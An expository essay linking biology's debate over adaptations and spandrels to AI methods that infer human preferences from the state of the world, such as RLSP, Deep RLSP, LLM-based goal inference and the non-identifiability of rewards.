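# Inferring purpose from optimized outcomes without mistaking side effects for goals

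## What it means to read purpose from an outcome

Inferring purpose from an outcome means working out, from the result alone, what a person or process was directed at. Archaeologists do this with tools, and biologists with the parts of organisms. More recently, AI researchers have tried to give machines the same ability, so that a household robot could learn what people want from the state of their homes. The inference is difficult because anything with a purpose also has features that served no purpose, and these can look like the features that did.

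Suppose a robot starts work in a room it has never seen. A vase stands unbroken on the floor, the carpet is threadbare along a line between two doors, and the battery drawer is half empty. A human visitor knows enough about vases, carpets and batteries to conclude quickly that the owner likes the vase whole, puts up with the wear on the carpet, and took the batteries because something needed them. A robot that assumes only that people tend to get what they want can't tell which of these three outcomes the owner wanted.

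*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested a program in simulated rooms much like this one. The program inferred from the unbroken vase that the owner, Alice, cared about vases, since relatively few ways of behaving in that room would have left it intact. It also put a small positive value on carpets, because the routes to one of the doors mostly ran over carpet. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was running. The program inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she did not want batteries, because it could barely distinguish the two wishes from the evidence. These mistakes did no harm in the simulation, but a robot in a real house that acted on a supposed dislike of batteries might throw out the spares.

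A *target* is an outcome that the person or process was directed at, as an end or a means. The running train and the fresh battery inside it are both targets. A *side effect*, or by-product, is an outcome that came about with the target but was not a reason anyone acted, like the gap in the drawer or the wear on the carpet. A *constraint* limits which outcomes were possible, regardless of what anyone wanted. If carpet covers the only way from door to door, even people who hate carpet will walk on it. *Spurious teleology* is the error of assigning a purpose to a side effect, a constraint or an accident. The program's positive value for carpets is a minor example.

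Too much caution can also do harm. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase well away from Alice's route, its survival was no longer evidence of what Alice wanted. The program therefore gave its survival almost no weight, and the robot broke the vase on the way to a different goal.

Biologists have argued over such errors since the nineteenth century and have developed tests to detect them. No published work appears to connect their research to the work on robots, so applying any of their ideas about organisms to living rooms is an extrapolation.

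### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the central distinction in 1984 with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the toy lets only the smallest reach the bottom. In the version that Luque (2016) retells in *From Toys to Games*, the smallest balls are also the green ones. The toy therefore selected both the small balls and the green ones, but only their size got them through the holes. There was selection *for* smallness and selection *of* green balls. In another telling by Sober, which the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes, the smallest balls are black, and the toy sorts them just as well.

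In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when organisms with it have a higher average fitness than organisms without it. Selection of a trait requires only a correlation with fitness, so there can be selection of a useless trait that tends to occur with a useful one.

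Sober was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that anything could make it true that selection was for one trait and not for another that always occurs with it. Fodor argued that nature has no mind with which to prefer one of them, and that no general law ranks traits by fitness. Yet he accepted that the toy's mechanism makes it sort balls by shape or size and not by colour. Sober asked why nature should not contain similar mechanisms, and pointed out that biologists think they have excellent evidence of selection for DDT resistance in farm pests. He also thought that there are laws about fitness once one specifies the environment.

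That reply seems right, but it establishes only that there is a fact about what the selection was for, and finding that fact is harder. Someone who sees only a heap of small green balls cannot tell whether they were selected for size or colour. They need to look at the holes, or drop in a large green ball. The robot in the living room starts in the same position, with only the outcome to look at. The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* argues that biologists seldom establish what selection was for. It says that talk of "selection for" usually reflects the observer's dispositions, with possible exceptions where the evidence is unusually full, such as Peter and Rosemary Grant's work on Darwin's finches.

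Luque objects instead that selection need not filter anything out. In Luque's simulation, each blue ball made two new copies of itself per generation and each red ball made one. By the seventh generation there were 547 blue balls and 53 red, and no ball had disappeared. All the balls were the same size, so there was selection for colour but not for size. The distinction therefore holds without the sieve, and someone inferring purpose from an outcome cannot count on finding items that were filtered out.

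### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known attack on careless talk of function is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The paper opens with the central dome of St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic, with an evangelist at the top and, in the narrow part below, a man pouring water from a pitcher to represent a biblical river. Gould and Lewontin argued that a dome on arches has to have spandrels (later critics disputed this) and that the mosaicists made good use of them. The pictures suit the spaces so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them.

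They charged that biologists regularly get this backwards. The habit starts with splitting an organism into "traits" and explaining each as the best design for some job. When a part turns out to be less than ideal, the biologist calls it a compromise with the needs of other parts, so even bad design counts as evidence of good design overall. Their favourite warning was the human chin, which they regarded as the product of two growth fields in the jaw rather than a thing with its own history. Researchers are still studying the chin, and *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues, 2026) examines the question using the skulls and jaws of apes.

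A similar split happens in the robot's case. Shah and colleagues described each room to their program as a list of features, including "standing on a carpet". Without that feature, the program could not have inferred that Alice had any preference about carpets.

Gould and Lewontin also charged that biologists accept a story because it is plausible and, when it fails, tell another. Their example was Barash's 1976 study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to a lesser extent their own mates, most fiercely the first time. Barash's explanation was that a male guards against being cuckolded while it can still happen. But the males might have learned that the dummy was not a real bird. Barash could have separated the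 two explanations by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after laying, but he did not. When Morton and colleagues repeated the work on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. Morton and colleagues then suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in their species, which would make both results adaptive.

Gould and Lewontin offered a list, incomplete by their own account, of other explanations to consider:

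- Chance. In a finite population a gene variant can take over by luck, even against selection. A new mutation with an advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of ever becoming established, so one with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times in 100.
- Selection on something else. In mice, selection for body size alone changes brain size too.
- Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if the extra young all starve and the population is no better off. Corals, on the other hand, can fit the local current because the current moulds them as they grow.
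- Several equally good solutions. *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts reach thick, white, squat shells by 12 combinations of developmental routes. History decides which population takes which, and it may be fruitless to ask why one is better.
- Later use of a part that was there already, like the mosaics in the spandrels.

Here, an *adaptation* is a trait that natural selection shaped for the effect it has. A *spandrel* is a trait that arose as a by-product of other traits. An *exaptation* is a trait that is now useful for something it was not originally selected for, and a spandrel can become one.

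None of this shows that adaptations are rare. Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. Their argument is about the tests a claim of purpose should pass before anyone believes it, and the bluebird example supports that argument well.

### What adaptationists defend

The debate over adaptationism began before 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces it through Ronald Fisher, whose 1930 book treated natural selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, and Sewall Wright, who took a more pluralist view.

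One reply is that apparent design is real and needs explaining. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, borrows an observation from the theologian William Paley that the way a watch's parts fit together shows it has a purpose, even if the watch is broken. So the imperfections of organisms don't show that they lack purposes. The other reply is that looking for functions works. The biologist Ernst Mayr, answering Gould and Lewontin in 1983, credited the question "what is this organ for?" with every advance in physiology, which is surely too strong. In Gardner's more careful description of the method, a biologist works out what an organism would be like if it were optimal, compares that with the real one, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of having missed some of the biology. Gardner says that critics who complain that this ignores rival hypotheses have mistaken a research method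 for a hypothesis.

Gould and Lewontin would see that as the bluebird story again, with a new model replacing each one that fails. Much depends on whether anyone tests the new model. The suggestion about scarce females could have been useful if someone had counted females, but it was worth very little when it was only used to reconcile two results.

Much of the dispute over adaptationism comes from confusing different claims. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes three kinds. *Empirical* adaptationism is the claim that selection is everywhere, that little constrains it, and that one can largely predict how evolution turns out from selection alone. *Explanatory* adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the great question of biology and that selection answers it. *Methodological* adaptationism is only the advice to begin by looking for adaptation and good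 design.

None of these views entails another, and Godfrey-Smith gives examples of people who could hold one but not another. Richard Dawkins, on this reading, accepts the explanatory view but not the empirical one. His view would be unaffected if most molecular genetic change were random drift, because drift does not build complex organs such as eyes. Someone else might think selection all-powerful and still deny that biology has a single most important question. Perhaps George Williams thought selection dominant but wanted biologists to invoke adaptation only when they had to. A biologist who believes that constraints are common but hard to see might look for the optimum first, because departures from it would show where the constraints are. The views can still support each other. If selection usually is the explanation, it is a sensible first guess, and Gould and Lewontin wanted to take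 that support away.

Godfrey-Smith's scheme was about biologists, but it fits the robot surprisingly well. Shah and colleagues start from the idea that a lived-in room is "already optimized for what humans want", which is close to empirical adaptationism about rooms. That assumption holds for the vase but not for the carpet. A robot could drop it and still use the method of guessing at a goal first and then watching for what does not fit. Explanatory adaptationism is easier to defend for a robot than for a biologist. Godfrey-Smith objected that a question is only important *to* someone, and for a household robot that someone can be its owner.

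### How far selection resembles planning

Gould and Lewontin took their opening examples from human life because they thought people see constraints more easily there, so applying their lesson to human surroundings is a fairly small step. Selection in nature also works much like breeders choosing which animals will reproduce, a comparison made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. In both cases a variant is common because of something it does, and its other effects spread with it.

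Unlike people, selection has no foresight. The blog post *Evolution as Tinkering* (2008) quotes a passage in which the biologist François Jacob argues that selection should not be compared to an engineer, first because an engineer works to a plan made beforehand. Selection can act only on effects that have occurred, while people act on effects they expect. They can therefore knowingly wear out a carpet without wanting it worn. They can also act for a goal that never appears in the outcome, as when someone sets a mousetrap in a house without mice.

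People also want several things at once. Gardner's biologist knows in advance that organisms look designed to maximise their fitness, counting their effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness. The biologist can work out which body or behaviour would be best only because this overall aim is fixed. The robot does not know its owner's overall aim in advance. The owner may want the vase whole, the train running and a short walk to the door, and these wishes can conflict. Whenever the room does not fit one supposed wish, the robot can also suppose another to explain the mismatch, which is the habit Gould and Lewontin criticised.

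The robot has one big advantage over someone studying a clam's ridges, which is that people can tell it what they want. They can demonstrate a task, choose between options or rate them, and an owner can say outright that the carpet does not matter. But people leave things out. In the example Shah and colleagues use to introduce their method, Alice sends the robot to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase.

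## How AI systems infer goals from the state they find

Shah and colleagues adapted *inverse reinforcement learning* to fill the gap in Alice's instructions. In the usual form of this method, a program watches someone act and infers which reward function would explain their actions. A reward function assigns each state of the world a number, which here represents how much Alice wants that state. If Alice walks around the vase every morning although the straight line is shorter, a reward function that penalizes broken vases explains the detour, while one that ignores vases does not.

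Shah and colleagues used a simple reward function, a weighted sum of the features they had listed for each room, such as the number of broken vases. The program infers what Alice wants by finding these few weights, written together as θ.

### The noisily rational human

Real people take wrong turnings. If the program assumed that Alice always acts perfectly, one clumsy step could rule out the correct reward function. Researchers therefore often model people as *noisily rational* (the technical term is Boltzmann-rational), which means that they might choose anything, but better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

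P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ that was open to them

where r(c) is the reward of the option and β measures how rational the person is. With β at zero, all options are equally likely. With β at 1, an option worth 2 more than another is about 7.4 times as likely, and one worth 4 more is about 55 times as likely. As β grows without limit, the person only ever picks the best.

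Psychologists and economists use the same formula, and Jeon and colleagues give an argument for it. If all we know about a person is that their choices earn, on average, a reward within a certain distance of the best available, the formula gives the distribution that fits this fact without further assumptions. This is a fair defence of it as a default, but it doesn't show that people make mistakes in the way the formula describes. The formula treats mistakes as random, and as rarer the more reward they lose. If Alice takes a long way round every day out of habit, the program will infer that she prefers that route.

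The model also fits badly when someone is still learning. A person in a new kitchen may keep the pans in awkward places for a few weeks before finding better ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches such a learner. They prove that a program can recover the learner's preferences to a guaranteed standard in some versions of the problem, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

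Jeon and colleagues also extend the formula to cases where nobody sees the person choose. If shoes are in a neat row by the front door, their owner must have lined them up, and so in effect chose that arrangement over the other possible ones. The method's weakness is that the robot has to guess which other arrangements were possible. If the shoes stand in a narrow rack that holds them only side by side, the neat row is poor evidence that anyone cares about neatness.

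### Summing over every possible past

A robot that starts work in Alice's room sees one state, s₀, and none of the actions that led to it. Shah and colleagues' answer was to consider every history that could have ended there. A history τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × Π [ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

with one bracket for each time step. The term π is the probability that a noisily rational Alice with weights θ takes action aₜ in state sₜ, counting all the reward she can expect from then on. The term T is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The probability of the room as the robot finds it is then

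p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summing over every history τ that ends in s₀

and the program looks for the weights that make this as large as possible.

Only π depends on what Alice wants. If a feature of the room would have turned out the same whatever she wanted, it is not evidence for one set of weights over another, and the program has no reason to treat it as a goal. In one test room, a toy train ran round a track. Its position changed at every step, but assuming that Alice preferred a particular position did not help to explain where the train was, so the program gave its position no weight. A rival method penalised any departure from the state the robot found, so its robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving.

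Even a small room has far too many histories to list. With five possible moves at each step and twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of moves. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), avoids listing them by pooling all the histories that pass through the same state at the same time. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights θ.
2. Work out how a noisily rational Alice with those weights would act in every state at every time. This calculation runs backwards from the last moment, because the value of an action depends on what she can do afterwards.
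3. For every state and time, compute the feature totals she could expect from there to the end, such as the number of steps on carpet.
4. Run forwards from the starting state and track how likely Alice is to be in each state at each time. Alongside this, keep a running total of how the weights would have to change to make the histories leading there more probable.
5. Take the total for the state that the robot actually found, divide it by the probability of that state, and move the weights a little in the direction it gives. Then go back to step 2, until the weights settle.

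In step 4, the program calculates the change for a single history roughly by taking the features that occur in it and subtracting the features expected from someone with the current weights. If the history contains fewer broken vases than expected, the weight on broken vases goes down. Step 5 then in effect averages these changes over all the histories that end in s₀, counting the more probable histories more heavily. Shah and colleagues also included a prior that favours small weights unless the evidence supports large ones.

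The weights come from assuming that Alice was heading for s₀, so they tend to give s₀ the highest reward, and a robot that followed them alone would often stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to the reward Alice had specified, with a tuning factor to set the balance. The inferred reward could still make the robot act when the specified reward was zero everywhere. In a room with apple trees, a basket that had been empty now held two apples. The program inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot kept picking them.

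All this relied on generous assumptions, as Shah and colleagues acknowledged. They gave the program the rules of each room, wrote the features by hand, and kept the rooms small enough for it to check every state. The rules matter most for telling targets from side effects, because without them the program cannot compute what would have happened anyway and so cannot determine whether a person produced a feature.

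### Ten trips past a vase

A small calculation shows roughly how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes to the door, and one breaks a vase. Suppose also that β is 1 and each trip is a separate choice.

If she does not care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase survives a trip with probability 0.5. If breaking it reduces her reward by 2 units, the probability that she takes the safe route is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. An intact vase after one trip is therefore about 1.8 times as likely with the penalty as without it (0.88/0.5), which is evidence hardly worth acting on.

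A broken vase stays broken, so one that is intact after ten trips must have survived all ten. The probability of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if Alice doesn't care about the vase and 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, if she does. An intact vase is therefore about 288 times as likely if she cares. A robot that began by thinking there was a 1% chance that she cared would now think it about 74% likely.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If β is 0.5, so that Alice is more careless, the intact vase favours the same penalty over indifference by only about 45 to 1. If the dangerous route was blocked all along, the vase would have survived whatever she wanted, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1. The ratio also can't exceed 1,024 to 1, because an Alice who would never break a vase keeps it intact with probability 1, and an Alice who doesn't care does so with probability 1/1,024. Ten trips can therefore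 show quite convincingly that she minds breaking the vase, but not whether she minds a lot or an enormous amount.

### Simulating the past with learned models

A program can check every state in a small grid of squares, but not when a body's joints move continuously. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) introduced Deep RLSP, a version that replaces the exact sums with neural networks. They tested it on simulated bodies with such joints, including a two-legged "cheetah".

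Deep RLSP learns its features instead of having a person specify them. A network learns to encode each state of the simulated body as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state, and those numbers become the features. Lindner and colleagues kept this step separate from the inference about goals. Otherwise, a network free to learn any features that explain a single observed state might produce a useless reward of 1 for exactly that state and 0 for every other.

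Two more networks let the program simulate the past. One estimates which action the person has just taken, given the state it led to, and the other estimates what the state was before that action. By alternating between them, the program can work backwards from the observed state one step at a time. For each update of the weights, it simulates backwards to some earlier state and adds up the features along the way. It then simulates forwards from that earlier state, with a simulated person who acts on the current weights, and adds up the features again. Finally, it shifts the weights towards the features of the backward run and away from those of the forward run.

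Suppose the current weights imply that Alice likes breaking vases. The backward run starts from an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout. In the forward run, the simulated Alice breaks it. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases, and the updates stop when the two runs agree.

Lindner and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that ignores the past and needs much less computation. If someone competent produced the observed state, that state is probably good, so the simpler method rewards states that resemble it. For each task, they first trained an expert on the true reward. They then gave both methods a few states from the expert's performance, trained a new controller on each inferred reward, and scored the controllers on the true reward. The hopper in the table is a one-legged body that should hop forwards, scored here with a penalty for falling over. Each score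 is an average of three runs.

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Shortcut, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 50 states | Shortcut, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 339 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | 6,078 | 4,504 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | 7,588 | 11,616 |
| Hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 1,667 | 2,078 |

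The pendulum result favors simulating the past, but only weakly. The average score of 303 had a standard error of 299 across three runs, so one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Lindner and colleagues also had to add examples of expert balancing to the data used to train Deep RLSP's networks, because a pendulum under random control falls over at once.

With one state from the backward-running cheetah, the shortcut came within 7% of the expert's score, while Deep RLSP scored less than half as much as the expert. With 50 states the gap narrowed, but the shortcut still scored much higher. Lindner and colleagues' explanation is that a single state specifies running very well. The state includes each joint's speed as well as its position, so one snapshot of a cheetah at full speed shows what it is doing. This sounds right for running, but a snapshot of an upright pole seems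 just as clear, and the shortcut failed completely on it. One possible reason is that the shortcut rewards more of whatever is in the snapshot, without limit. That helps with running, where more speed is better, but not with balancing, which requires keeping everything near a middle value. Deep RLSP can correct an overshoot because it checks what its own weights would lead to.

Simulation did better when the task was more unusual. Lindner and colleagues took a single state from a cheetah that was balancing on its front leg and moving slowly forwards. Deep RLSP learned to do much the same, although it sometimes fell over, while the shortcut learned nothing that looked like balancing. Jumping was harder because one mid-air state gives little information about the jump, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching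 videos, because their attempt to measure similarity numerically failed.

The most useful comparison for rooms comes from the original grid worlds, where Lindner and colleagues ran both methods with the hand-written features. Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP had. The shortcut's failures show what reasoning about the past contributes. In the room where Alice had put a battery in the train, one battery was left, so the shortcut rewarded keeping batteries and the robot would not use the remaining one. In the orchard, the shortcut rewarded the robot for staying where it had started, and the robot neglected the furthest tree. The robot also broke the vase, partly because the feature counted broken vases. There were none in the state it observed, so the shortcut did not penalize breaking one. Counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed the problem.

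Simulating the past matters when the target is not plain from the state itself. A used-up battery, for example, makes sense only in light of what someone was doing. When the target is plain, as with a running cheetah, simulation adds work and errors, because each backward step is a guess that builds on the previous one. Lindner and colleagues found that going back 30 steps gave worse results than going back 10. They also described a case that more simulation would not easily settle, in which Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess would then be weak evidence of how clean he would like the room to be.

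Cognitive scientists have also used backward simulation to explain how people infer goals from a picture. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied snapshots of someone partway to a goal. A viewer who sees a figure next to a green key tends to conclude that it wants the key only as a means of reaching the blue gem behind the green door. An earlier program made such inferences by simulating complete journeys and discarding those that missed the observed position, which took over 300,000 journeys for each possible goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues instead started from the observed position and traced paths backwards, much as graphics software traces light from the camera back to the lamp. Their program needed about ten paths for comparable results, and its answers matched people's judgments well in three experiments.

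### Language models as a source of hypotheses

RLSP could only infer goals that someone had written into its list of features. More recent systems get their hypotheses from large language models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people want and why. A language model can suggest that a person is saving the batteries for a torch even if nobody listed torches as a feature.

Some of these systems still calculate probabilities explicitly but change where the hypotheses come from. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a program in which a language model proposes several hypotheses about, say, which restaurant someone is heading for, with a starting probability for each. The model then estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, and when the person moves, the program updates the probabilities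 by Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) takes a similar approach to beliefs and other hidden mental states, but discards unlikely hypotheses before doing the full calculation. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the hypotheses are short computer programs that can express subgoals and their order, and a robot planner with limited rationality tests how well each one explains a demonstration. All of these systems observe some behaviour, so their problem is easier than RLSP's.

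*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to a verbal version of Deep RLSP's forward comparison. A language model guesses a user's preferences, and an agent does the user's task according to that guess. If the result differs from what the user did, the model revises the guess to explain the difference, up to three times. It then splits compound preferences, such as "write conditionally and use emojis", into parts that can be tested separately. Finally, it scores each part against several of the user's examples, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for a strong confirmation, and drops any part whose average is below 0.25. This last step helps filter out accidents, since a user in the paper's grid world would pick up objects they felt neutral about if these lay on the way. PREDICT improved on simple imitation by 66% in that world. In a writing task,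 it beat an earlier preference-learning method by 41%, though another language model played the user.

Systems that infer goals from rooms mostly use the arrangement of objects. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to each make six arrangements of household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, shelves and other storage. Their system, ContextSortLM, has a language model write rules, such as keeping the sandwich ingredients together, for each of five arrangements by the same person. A second request merges these rules into a structured list, which can include two acceptable places for peanut butter. The model then completes a short piece of code that puts the new objects away. In familiar settings, ContextSortLM chose the same surface as the person 59% of the time, compared with 23% to 53% for the other systems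 tested.

That measure is demanding, and may be too demanding, because it compares the robot's choice with what a particular person did. When 108 raters compared the systems' arrangements, they tolerated most differences and objected mainly to items put in a special place where they didn't belong, such as the vegetable drawer.

ContextSortLM worked from written descriptions of the objects, whereas *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) starts with images from a camera on a robot arm. A vision-language model describes each object on a shelf by its contents, its packaging, whether it is edible and whether it stands upright. The system combines several views into a map of which objects are next to each other. The system then gives this map to a language model and asks it to infer how the shelf is organised and rank places for a new object. The robot chooses the highest-ranked place that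 its arm can reach.

On simulated shelves with several rows, the places the system chose scored 63% on a measure of similarity to the neighbouring objects, compared with 53% for a planner that looked only for free space. Kreis and colleagues also built shelves on which one attribute mattered and the others were random. There, the language model did somewhat better than a formula that weighted all the attributes equally, which could choose wrongly when several incidental attributes happened to match. This is an encouraging sign that such models can pick out the pattern that organises a shelf. But a computer generated the simulated shelves, and the score measures agreement with the pattern, so the experiment does not test whether the system could tell a pattern someone wanted from one that nobody intended.

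A robot can also decline to guess where an object belongs. The system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a small model of the user's placement habits and queries a language model when the small model is uncertain. It may also classify an object as not belonging in the room.

### Reading files and records

The same approach works on a computer, where the traces are richer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads screenshots, email and files and writes plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it might write that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with confidence 1.0, and needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. It stores the observations behind each sentence and an estimate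 of how quickly the sentence will go out of date. As new observations arrive, it retrieves related sentences and revises them.

Eighteen people judged sentences the system had written from their own email. On average, they rated about 76% of the sentences as accurate, including all of the highest-confidence sentences. These results are good, but they cover every kind of sentence, including many about what someone is doing or knows, which is easier to read from a screen than what they want.

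The language model's confidence is also produced differently from RLSP's odds on the vase. It is a judgment about the evidence, made without adding up the pasts in which the user had no such wish. That judgment can draw on far more knowledge of the world than Shah and colleagues could write into a grid, including the fact that people wear out carpets without meaning to. But nobody can check it line by line, as they can with the vase calculation.

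Some newer work tries to sort the evidence before interpreting it. *FileGram* (2026) separates what users write and edit themselves from material they downloaded or that came with a template, on the grounds that the user's own work carries much more information about them. It also records the sequence of operations, such as creating, reading and reorganising files, so it has part of the history that RLSP had to infer. *HippoCamp* (2026) tests whether agents can build a profile of a person from the contents of their files, how their folders are organised and when things happen. In one task, the agent must combine calendars and messages with past routines to plan the person's afternoon on a given date.

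*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that first collects detailed rules about how one user behaves in particular situations. A language model then condenses these into a few statements about the user's goals and when they would want help. The model's instructions include a warning not to treat "a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference". For example, someone who opens an expenses program every Friday may well hate using it.

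## Why one outcome fits many different goals

Someone who opens an expenses program every Friday may enjoy it, may hate it but need the money, or may do it out of habit, and watching more Fridays will not show which. The vase example has the same problem. Ten safe trips favoured an Alice who cares about the vase by about 288 to 1 over an Alice who doesn't care and chooses her route at random. But other people who don't care about the vase, or who would even like to see it broken, could leave it intact as often as someone who cares.

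The careful Alice took the safe route with probability 0.88, because β was 1 and breaking the vase lowered her reward by 2 units. For a second Alice, breaking the vase raises the reward by 2 units, but β is −1, which makes better options less likely. The formula multiplies β by the reward, so the two sign changes cancel and she also takes the safe route with probability 0.88. A third Alice wants nothing and takes the safe route 88% of the time out of habit. All three are equally likely to leave the vase intact after ten trips, and observing a thousand more trips would not help distinguish them.

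### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's good sense, biases and blunders. They then imagine a program that already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The program still has to divide that behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and any reward function fits if the planner is chosen to suit it. Three of the possible divisions are trivial to construct:

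- The person is rational, in a short-sighted way, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.
- The person is anti-rational and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else.
- The person has no preferences, and their behaviour is fixed regardless of the reward.

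The same reversal applies to a sensible explanation of someone's behavior. If a mostly rational planner with reward R fits Alice's behavior, the opposite planner with reward −R fits it equally well.

This would not matter if the aim were only to predict Alice. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions, unlike two sets of preferences that fit the same behavior. A robot that serves R protects the vase, while one that serves −R smashes it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that if the robot knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

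### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational Alice seriously, but a preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A full account of Alice has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the trivial accounts consists of that program plus a line or two, so it is close to the minimum length. The anti-rational account is also barely longer than a sensible one, because it only reverses both signs.

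The sensible account is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it also has to record where Alice's behaviour departs from her wishes and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to include that this is a bias, how strong it is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The prices people offered do not contain this information. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

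This is the weakest step in the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but they would have to know the right answer already. The problem of R and −R doesn't depend on the conjecture and is the more worrying of the two for a robot.

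Choosing among these goals requires an assumption about the planner or the reward that does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share some of them, because people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Noisy rationality with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out the anti-rational Alice, but it leads to the wrong goal for the Alice who acts from habit.

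A much weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a program's model of a person can be before its conclusions fail. With enough data, a program that assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best behaviour if the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one, however they distribute their mistakes. To correctly rank every way of behaving, the program needs a formula that is right except for the value of β. A program that assumes perfect rationality does not tolerate these errors. The first condition is fairly mild, although a person who habitually takes a detour would violate it.

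### Rewards that differ but produce the same behaviour

Suppose the program is entitled to assume that Alice is rational. Many reward functions still fit her, for a reason that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found while studying how to train programs. Engineers often add bonuses for progress so that a program learns faster, and some bonuses have the unfortunate effect of changing what the program learns to do. Ng and colleagues showed which ones are safe. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

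γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% as much. The addition leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, and no other kind is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

Suppose a chain has three states (a hall, a carpet and a kitchen), and the episode ends when Alice reaches the kitchen. She gets a reward of 10 for arriving there and nothing for anything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 on the carpet and 0 elsewhere.

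| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to carpet | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Stay on the carpet | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Carpet back to hall | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Carpet to kitchen | 10 | −10 | 0 |

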